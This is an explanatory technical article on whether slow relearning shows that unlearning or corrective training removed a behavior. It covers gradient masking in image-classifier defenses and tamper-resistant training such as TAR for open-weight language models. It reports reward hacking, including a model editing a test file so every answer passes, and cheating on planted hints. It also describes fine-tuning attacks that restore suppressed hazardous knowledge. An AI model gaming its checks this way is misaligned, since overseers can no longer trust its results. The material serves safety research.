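# Training methods that slow relearning without erasing the underlying behavior

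## Slow relearning and removal are different things

A relearning test checks whether a machine-learning model has lost an unwanted behavior or has only stopped showing it. The tester takes a corrected model, trains it on the unwanted behavior again, and measures how much training it takes to bring the behavior back. The test comes from machine unlearning, in which researchers try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its data. Safety researchers now apply it to unwanted habits as well as unwanted knowledge.

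Reward hacking is one such habit. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. In a small example from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model is supposed to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can also edit the test file so that every answer passes. Applying a flat penalty each time a detector caught this trick during training brought the hacking below 20% and let the score for honest solutions keep rising. Training meant to stop an unwanted behavior, as in this example, is called corrective training.

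A low rate of hacking after correction does not show what the model still contains. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using a related form of cheating. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions included a planted hint pointing to a wrong option, and the example answers followed the hint. Among questions the model answered correctly without a hint, the exploit rate is the share on which it switched to the planted wrong answer when the hint was added. This rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on the cheating examples. Corrective fine-tuning on honest answers to hinted questions then cut it to 5.9%, well below the original rate.

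Training the corrected model on 2,000 hint-following examples brought its exploit rate back up to 35.5%, half its old level. A second corrective method, PEARL, did better. It uses reinforcement learning and starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer so that the model practices recovering from one. PEARL brought the rate down to 2.0%, and the same retraining raised it only to 21.8%.

He and colleagues describe their work as a step toward "more durable post-hoc removal", but they measured durability, which does not establish that PEARL removed more of the cheating. Removal is a stronger claim because it means that the model no longer holds the information or machinery that produced the behavior. Another possible explanation is obstruction, in which the basis of the behavior remains in the model but some kinds of further training have become slow or unstable. A relearning test measures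 relearning resistance, the amount of training (in steps, data or compute) that the behavior needs to return under a stated procedure. Both removal and obstruction can produce high relearning resistance.

### What fast and slow return support

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy on them, and treats a short time as a sign that the model retained information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case. After edits meant to suppress a memorized secret, the model recovered it within one to three training steps on the secret, compared with two for the unedited model. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed.

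Fast relearning probably shows that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but retraining on a fact also teaches it, and a model that had never learned the fact might pick it up quickly too. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) controls for this using invented people and their birth cities. Kaleem retrained unlearned models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half, whose cities the retraining never mentioned, and did the same with a model that had never learned any of them. On a scale where the never-taught model's gain is 0 and the gain of a model that still held the facts is 1, versions of the larger test model treated with negative preference optimization (NPO), a common unlearning method, scored between 0.70 and 0.84. They had therefore kept some information about the people left out of the retraining. Fast relearning is good evidence of suppression when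 a never-taught model is used for comparison.

If a behavior were gone, relearning it would be slow, but something else could also slow the training. Slow relearning therefore shows that the behavior is gone only if nothing else caused the slowdown.

Researchers had reason early on to doubt that slow relearning shows removal. The Anamnesis Index, a refinement of relearn time, divides the number of steps an unlearned model needs to relearn the forgotten data by the number needed by a model trained from scratch without that data. A value far below 1 means that some information remains. *CovarNav* (2023) adds that a value considerably above 1 may mean the unlearning substantially altered the model's weights. Removal can at most make a model relearn as slowly as one that never learned the data, so any further slowness must have another cause. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned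 a class of handwritten digits produced fewer of those digits after a short retraining than a generator that had never seen the class. The comparison rests on a single run of 50 updates, but all the unlearned models for that dataset showed the same result.

### How training moves a model

Understanding what else can slow training requires a rough idea of how training works. A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far that output is from the one the trainer wants. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would change, per unit of weight, if that weight rose slightly.

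Gradient descent uses these slopes to lower the loss. At each step, it multiplies each weight's slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from that weight. It then computes new slopes and repeats.

A slope is accurate only at the point where the computer measured it, and curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. The loss is like a valley with the best weights at the bottom. A long step that is safe in a wide valley crosses the floor of a narrow one and lands higher up the far side, where the steeper slope makes the next step even longer. Training then makes the model steadily worse, which is called divergence. For a quadratic loss with curvature h and learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by exactly 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/h.

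Real models have billions of weights, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. When all weights share one learning rate, the direction of highest curvature limits how large that rate can be.

Trainers can reduce this effect with warm-up, which starts the learning rate low and raises it gradually. They can also choose an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, that scales updates differently across weights. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Muon evens out the update across the directions of a whole weight matrix.

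### Two weights

A simple example is a model with two weights, A and B, whose old behavior returns when both reach their targets. The loss is ½(a² + b²), where a and b are the errors, or the gaps between each weight and its target. Both errors start at 1. The slope along each weight equals its error, and the curvature in both directions is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step leaves 0.9 of each error, so 0.9ⁿ remains after n steps. If the behavior counts as relearned once the errors drop below 1%, relearning takes 44 steps.

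We can now divide weight A by 100 and have the model multiply it by a fixed 100 before using it. This reparameterization changes the stored weight but keeps every output the same, so both errors are still exactly 1, and nobody could detect the change only by querying the model.

A training step, however, now changes the error far more. A small change in the stored weight moves the model's output 100 times as far, so the slope along that weight is 100a instead of a. The fixed multiplier then enlarges the resulting step by another factor of 100. A step at learning rate η therefore changes the error by −10,000ηa, which means the curvature along weight A has risen from 1 to 10,000. At the old rate of 0.1, the first step turns an error of 1 into −999, and the second turns that into 998,001.

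The trainer therefore has to lower the learning rate, because training diverges at any rate above 0.0002. At 0.0001, training is stable and the error in A disappears in one step. But the unmodified weight B has the same learning rate, so its error is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step and takes about 46,050 steps to fall below 1%. Even at the best fixed rate, just under 0.0002, this takes about 23,000 steps. Warm-up does not help, because the curvature is as high at the end of training as at the start.

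An optimizer that divides each weight's step by that weight's curvature cancels the factor of 10,000. At a rate of 0.1, both errors again shrink by a tenth per step, and the step count returns to 44. Adam would help less, because it cancels the factor of 100 in the gradient but not the factor of 100 built into the model.

The number of steps needed to relearn the old behavior rose from 44 to 46,050, but the model still computed the same function and was just as close to the old behavior. The training slowed relearning without removing any of the behavior, and the slowdown lasted only as long as the trainer used plain gradient descent.

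In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind in real language models. They also set out the classical theory for the fastest method that uses gradients alone. On a bowl-shaped loss, the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to the distance the weights must travel and to the square root of the highest curvature, so doubling the distance has the same effect as quadrupling the curvature. Erasing the basis of a behavior might well lengthen the distance, while rewriting weight A raised the curvature without lengthening the distance. A tester who knows only the number of steps cannot tell whether distance or curvature increased it.

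### The same model under different training

The number of steps needed to relearn a behavior depends on both the model and the training procedure. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Distance Is Not Enough*, using a language model with about a billion weights. They took one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that had unlearned a set of fictitious biographies, and retrained it under a range of settings, each time for one pass through the forgotten and retained data. Extraction strength measures how much of the forgotten text the model can complete, from 0 to 1. Utility summarizes its performance on everything else. AdamW is a common variant of Adam, Adagrad is another optimizer that adapts the step for each weight, and SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches of data.

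| Optimizer | Learning rate | Extraction strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | – | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 |
| AdamW | 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.592 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| Adagrad | 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.590 |

A tester who tried only SGD would report perfect resistance to relearning. AdamW's lowest learning rate barely changes the model, but doubling that rate recovers much of the forgotten text. At the highest AdamW rate, the text seems to stay forgotten, but the retraining also damages the model as a whole. Chen and colleagues sensibly propose disregarding a setting as a test of robustness if it recovers little from any of the unlearned models.

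Rosati and colleagues found the same sensitivity to learning rate in an eight-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the material to be forgotten. The model had not regained 60% accuracy after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, but it needed only 40 steps at five times that rate. Even the original model, before any unlearning, took 93 steps at the lowest rate and 10 at the highest.

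The amount of retraining also matters. When He and colleagues repeated their experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B, PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning were equally durable after 500 examples of cheating, but the fine-tuned model was more durable after 2,000. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that evaluations measure retraining differently, by tokens, steps, compute or effort. They write that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best result to survive testing by other teams is resistance to several hundred steps.

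### Three outcomes that look alike

When a corrected model no longer shows a behavior and retraining fails to bring it back, one possible explanation is that the behavior was removed. In that case, the model should relearn it at about the same pace as a model that was never taught it, which would still make some progress. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model that had never seen the biographies reached an extraction strength of 0.365 after ten passes through them. The unlearned checkpoint in the table started lower but reached 0.999, so removal does not explain its early resistance.

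Relearning can also be slow because something obstructs it, such as high curvature or an inactive ReLU. ReLUs are units, found in many networks, that output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes toy networks in which a suppressed feature survives behind such a threshold, and restoring a single number, the unit's old bias, partly exposes it again. A ReLU also passes no gradient back on inputs that leave it below its threshold, so ordinary training on those inputs cannot reach whatever lies behind it. The paper does not claim that language models unlearn this way.

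The remaining possibility is that the correction damaged the model so badly that it can no longer learn much of anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied the same relearning procedure to eleven unlearned versions of one language model. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Three versions regained at most about one point. By this measure they would be the most resistant of the versions that had forgotten anything, but their unlearning methods had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity by a factor of hundreds or more. Three other versions regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so they had nothing to regain.

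Rosati and colleagues count it as a success when a model collapses during an attacker's retraining, because the attacker ends up with nothing usable. But if the test is meant to determine whether a behavior is still in the weights, a collapse at any stage means the test has failed.

Testing the model on ordinary tasks before and after retraining easily catches this sort of damage. Telling removal from obstruction is harder, because an obstructed model can pass all of those tests. The two-weight example suggests changing the retraining procedure. If another optimizer or learning rate brings the behavior back far faster than a never-taught model could learn it under the same settings, the basis for the behavior was still there. Failing to find such a procedure is much weaker evidence of removal, because the tester may have missed one. Casper and colleagues list pruning, model merging, quantization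 (storing the weights at lower precision) and distillation among the modifications nobody has yet tried adversarially against tamper-resistant training.

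## Gradient masking in image classifiers: the precedent from 2018

Researchers who defend image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defenses seemed to stop attackers from finding such changes. Several of these defenses had only broken the attackers' search method. The pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and a different search found them.

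### How attackers search

An altered picture of this kind is called an adversarial example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it as an image that is very close to the original but that the classifier labels incorrectly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit on the change is 0.031 per pixel, or about 8 of 256 levels. Their standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labels 95% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks within this limit can reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to roughly zero.

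Attackers use gradients because there are far too many possible changes to try one by one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values, and one gradient calculation gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of them. Attackers keep the model's weights fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

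All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and has to work from the network's outputs or from a similar network.

### Masked gradients

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Their simplest example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Small changes to an image don't affect the output until a different training image becomes the most similar, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. But adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

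They then examined defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients close to the training images. A one-step attack on the distilled network failed. They next queried the network, trained a substitute network on its outputs, and attacked the substitute, which had ordinary gradients. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting they tried. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that attackers can get around any defense that interferes with the search for misclassified images without correcting the wrong predictions.

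### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They distinguish three kinds and give a way to attack each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step that has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and changing the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where a digit flips.

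The attacker can run the real encoding when computing the network's answer (the forward pass) and replace it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient (the backward pass). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. If a defense only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can skip it on the backward pass. The attacker still has to run the real defense on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it on both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed.

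Stochastic gradients come from defenses that add randomness. One such defense, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in every layer, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. An attacker can average the gradients over several random draws, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. Averaging ten draws per step was enough to break this defense. Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

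Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long computation before it classifies anything. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both do this. They use a generative model, which has learned what normal images look like, to replace the input with a similar image that the model finds plausible. Differentiating through such a loop amounts to differentiating through a very deep network, and the gradient becomes a product with a factor for every layer. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. (A later safeguard for language models, *Gradient Immunity* (2026), includes a layer built to block gradients on purpose.)

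In principle, the attacker can avoid the loop with a change of variables. Defense-GAN's generator turns a list of numbers, z, into an image of a handwritten digit. The attacker searches over z instead of pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce, and a perfect cleaning step would return it unchanged. The gradient then has to pass through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterization, though it does not change the model's weights.

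The change of variables produced an adversarial example for every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. These examples failed against the real Defense-GAN because its imperfect cleaning step altered the images. The researchers then used a smooth approximation of that step, which lowered accuracy only to 55%. They also used a smooth approximation against PixelDefend.

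### The defenses of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues checked how common the problem was by reviewing the papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Nine of the papers described defenses that were meant to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven of these defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

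| Defense | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
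| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the image datasets differ in difficulty and the limits on how much an image can be changed also vary. Local intrinsic dimensionality is an odd case because its designers offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Still, the drops are large where the designers had reported a figure for the same limit. Thermometer encoding fell from 50% to 0%, and PixelDefend from 46% to 9%.

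Adversarial training held up because it changes the predictions themselves. The trainer runs projected gradient descent against the current network to find altered images that fool it, then trains the network to label them correctly. This repeats until such images become hard to find. The gradients stay useful throughout, and the method depends on them. Athalye and colleagues' attacks still succeeded on some images, as one would expect of a working search, but not often enough to contradict what the designers had reported. The protection is hard to achieve on large image collections, and training against one measure of distortion gives little protection under others.

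Whether adversarial training produces real robustness or masking also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Papernot and colleagues trained one network on one-step attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.15 and another on changes of up to 0.3, then attacked both with changes of 0.3. Direct attacks fooled the first network on 10% of images, but images made using a substitute network fooled it on 39%, so part of its apparent robustness was masking. Both kinds of attack fooled the second network on about 1% of images. Attack strength also mattered for thermometer encoding. Its designers combined it with adversarial training against their own, fairly weak attack and measured 80% accuracy. The stand-in attack cut that to 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

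### Five warning signs

A tester would like to notice masking without having to invent a new attack each time. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing for the wrong reason:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
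3. An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

Some signs of gradient masking were visible in the designers' results. Adversarial images made for another network had reduced the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67% accuracy, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Defense-GAN's designers had run an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image, and it fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.

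The list came with a warning that it might not cover every case, but a number of later papers treated a clean result as proof that nothing was masked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which shows none of the five signs. This defense adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how much to add. They trained an image network on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, using adversarial training both times. In one setting, a ten-step attack left the plain network with 50.9% accuracy and the noisy one with 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. Under the averaged ten-step attack, every version of the noise they tried made the network less accurate than the plain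 one.

The checklist probably missed this because its signs compare attacks with one another. Noise makes each gradient less accurate but not useless, so ten steps still work better than one, even though both work worse than they should. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the list, but concede that this may still miss some cases.

Other checks also have gaps. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a newer defense, compares computed gradients with the measured change in loss over very small steps. This catches incorrect gradients but misses those that are correct but of little use. The rewritten weight A in the two-weight example would pass, since its slope was correct at every point.

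Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attacks used to evaluate defenses. They replace the last layer of a defended network with one trained so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. They then run the original attack on this altered network. If the attack misses examples that are known to exist, its failure on the real defense is very little evidence that the defense works. The attacks used to evaluate eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

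Gradient masking still occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defense that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Under a standard set of attacks, the defense kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attacks that averaged over the noise and bypassed the step that combines the predictions reduced accuracy to 11%. Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, found gradients of exactly zero in ordinary trained networks whose confidence had reached the limits of computer arithmetic.

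### From inputs to weights

A relearning test is also a search, and it can fail to find a behavior that is still there. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, say that when gradients are obfuscated, changes to the image that fool the network still exist, so the network is no more robust than before. For the same reason, Athalye and colleagues reject attack time as a measure of robustness and don't count a defense that takes ten seconds to break as more robust than one that takes one second. Slow relearning is likewise not evidence that a behavior has been removed, though it may still deter an attacker who lacks the resources for the extra training.

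Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, treat the amount of fine-tuning as the counterpart of the number of attack steps. They applied six defenses against harmful fine-tuning to four language models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, though some only slightly. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defense kept one model below 0.07 throughout but considerably reduced its general ability. These runs show that resistance to a short attack is weak evidence of resistance to a longer one. They do not show that the harmful behavior was in the defended models all along, because training on 9,000 examples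 can also teach it.

The methods for overcoming obfuscated gradients also have counterparts in weight space. To average out noise, a tester can compute each gradient on more data. Rosati and colleagues tried this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, and it made little difference for most unlearning methods, though it did help with a model trained from the start on filtered data. They then rewrote the weights of 20 layers so that the outputs stayed the same and the curvature rose moderately, which resembles a change of variables. After the rewriting, the model unlearned with RMU recovered in about 23 steps, whereas before it had not recovered in 510. The untreated model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so the two then needed almost the same number of steps. They conclude that the loss had probably been too flat in the directions that mattered, the reverse of the steep valley in the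 two-weight example.

Unlike an image attack, which searches over inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged, retraining searches over weights and can damage the model it is supposed to test. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, such damage explains the drop in recovered text at AdamW's highest learning rate better than masking does, although the drop resembles the fifth warning sign.

Successful relearning is also harder to interpret than a successful adversarial attack. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the unchanged classifier on it and confirming that the input was altered within the agreed limit. Relearning has no agreed limit on how far the weights may move, and even a model that never had the behavior can learn it. The claim that a behavior is still present must therefore describe the model before retraining.

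### What counts as still present

One candidate definition uses the mutual information between a model's internal signals and the correct answers, which measures how much the signals reveal about the answers. If it is zero, no decoder of those signals can do better than guessing from how common each answer is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even this strict standard cannot guarantee slow relearning. Reparameterizing the weights, as in the two-weight example, does not change the mutual information, so any guarantee based on information alone has to hold for the reparameterized version that relearns fastest.

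They also construct a model with zero information that recovers in a single step. Its last part multiplies a fixed set of features by weights W and adds a constant. Setting W to zero makes the output the same for every input, so the output contains no information about the right answer. But the effect of a small change in W on the output depends only on the features, which haven't changed, so the model can learn from its gradients exactly as well as before.

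The reverse also happens. Another of their constructions is a model with a single weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at zero and is trained once on a secret label, either +1 or −1, and afterwards only on harmless examples with the label 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the secret moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, and each harmless example then shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 of them, it is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The weight's sign still reveals the secret label, so no information has been lost. But retraining on the secret at the same rate takes 44 steps to bring the error below 1%, the same number as for a model that never saw it.

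So a model can keep all the information about a behavior yet relearn it no faster than a model that was never taught it, or keep none of that information in its output and relearn the behavior at once. The second case is awkward for any definition of removal based only on information, because the features that make relearning easy are still in the model. Whether those features count as part of the old behavior depends on whether a model that was never taught the behavior would have them too.

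## Tampering Attack Resistance: training against simulated fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and a few steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. This attack is in effect a relearning test, except that the attacker keeps the resulting model. Some researchers therefore train models specifically for tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive deliberate changes to the weights. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a prominent early method from 2024. Its designers first reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, another team recovered most of the restricted knowledge in 1,000 steps, most reliably by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start.

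### Self-destructing models

TAR builds on self-destructing models, which Peter Henderson and four other researchers proposed in 2022. A pretrained language model is a good starting point for learning almost any language task, including harmful ones. Henderson's team looked for weights that would still be a good starting point for permitted tasks but a bad one for a chosen harmful task.

To find such weights, the developer simulates the attack during training. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, and an outer loop adjusts the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Meta-learning methods use the same two loops for the opposite purpose, to find weights that adapt quickly to new tasks. In a self-destructing model, the outer loop maximizes the attacker's loss.

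Henderson's team tried this on BERT, a small language model used mostly for classification. The training largely prevented BERT from learning to identify gender without harming its ability to classify professions. TAR attempts to keep a chatbot from relearning a whole field of knowledge, which is much harder than blocking one narrow classification task in a small model.

### How TAR trains a model

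Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the two loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. They wanted to keep knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks out of the model even after an attacker fine-tuned it on those subjects. They assumed the attacker has all the weights and can run a few thousand training steps. Someone with enough compute for a significant fraction of the original training could build an unrestricted model anyway.

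TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard is Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random direction to each token (a word or piece of a word). Training turns the model's internal activations toward these directions on the forget set, the texts whose content the model should lose. Training also continues ordinary next-token prediction on the retain set, the texts on which the model's performance should not drop.

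The trainer then runs 750 adversarial rounds. In each round, it copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The six simulated attacks for biology use different texts and learning rates, but all use AdamW at the full learning rate from the first step. At intervals during the attack, the trainer computes a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attack did not use. This loss is low when the attack is failing.

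The trainer also computes a retain loss on the original model. It combines the error in predicting retain-set text with a penalty for any shift in the model's activations on that text since the phase began. The trainer then changes the original weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses and discards the copy. If θ stands for the original weights, T for the tamper-resistance loss and R for the retain loss, TAR looks for the θ that minimizes

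λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness, and were 4 and 1 in the main experiments. Without the retain loss, the trainer could stop attackers from repairing the model by overwriting it with noise, but that would also make it useless to everyone else.

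Calculating the update exactly would take a great deal of compute because it depends on how a small shift in θ would affect the loss 64 training steps later. In plain gradient descent with learning rate α, each step multiplies the shift by I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. An exact calculation would have to apply 64 of these factors in a model with billions of weights.

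TAR uses a straight-through approximation instead. The attacked weights equal θ plus the change made by the attack, and TAR treats that change as a constant, so any shift in θ shifts the attacked weights by the same amount. The trainer can then compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to θ.

This is a crude approximation. In the two-weight example before the rewriting, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 0.9 of any shift, so only about 0.1% survives 64 steps, while the approximation assumes that all of it does. It also ignores the curvature. If TAR produces a model in a steep part of the loss, the steepness is probably a by-product, since neither the objective nor the approximate gradient directly promotes it.

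### Entropy instead of a reversed loss

Tamirisa and colleagues had to decide what the tamper-resistance loss should measure. The attacker minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. Henderson's approach would reverse the sign of this loss and push that probability toward zero. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximizing it can make training diverge.

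Tamirisa and colleagues therefore capped the reversed loss at 11.76, the cross-entropy of a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Even with the cap, the model learned only to sharply raise the attacker's loss in the first few steps of the simulated attack. The loss then fell again, so the attack still succeeded. This is probably because the early steps are the easiest to disrupt, since the attack has barely changed the weights by then.

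Tamirisa and colleagues then switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens and does not depend on which token is correct. TAR's outer loop maximizes the entropy of the attacked copy on hazardous text. As long as the copy assigns every token about the same probability, it cannot predict that text well. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack. They describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value rather than just raising its starting point.

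The effect lasted well beyond the 64 steps of the simulated attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on the finished model, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps and the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack brought down the loss of a model treated with LLMU, a standard unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps. Each increase in the length of the simulated attacks, from 8 up to 64 steps, made the high plateau in the attacker's loss last longer.

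### The reported results

The main test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons rather than instructions, and random guessing scores 25%. The final version of the paper reports 26 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other two, with 500 training steps per attack. The attacks differ in optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size and training text. The biosecurity results below are percentages of correct answers, and the last column is the average over all the attacks. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, excluding the subjects closest to the restricted one.

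| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attacks | Biosecurity after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial phase only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR (both) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Adapted self-destructing method | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |

After Random Mapping, the benchmark no longer detects the knowledge, but fine-tuning brings most of it back. Adding the adversarial phase keeps the average after attacks at 35.2%, but general knowledge falls almost 13 points below the untreated model's. The adapted self-destructing method, which uses the capped reversed loss, reduces general knowledge further and gives less protection.

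The model that went through only the adversarial phase answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly before the attacks and 35.5% after them. Most of these attacks train the model on biology text, which should not make it worse at biology, so they were probably breaking the model. The low score afterward therefore does not show that the knowledge was gone before the attacks. The complete TAR model shows signs of the same problem. Wherever its hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, its general knowledge was low too, whereas many of the comparison models kept theirs. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model is the attacker's problem, but an attack that breaks the model is not a valid test of relearning.

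Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that combined retain-set text with hazardous text, and accuracy after these attacks reached 58.7%. Adding a 64-step attack of this type to the simulations in the adversarial phase reduced that to 29.7%. This supports the researchers' claim that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it also suggests that TAR's resistance depends heavily on which attacks its designers simulated.

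Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that LoRA attacks broke TAR in the original tests. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. One possible reason the attacks succeeded is that these matrices start with no effect on the model and build up gradually, which may work like a warm-up.

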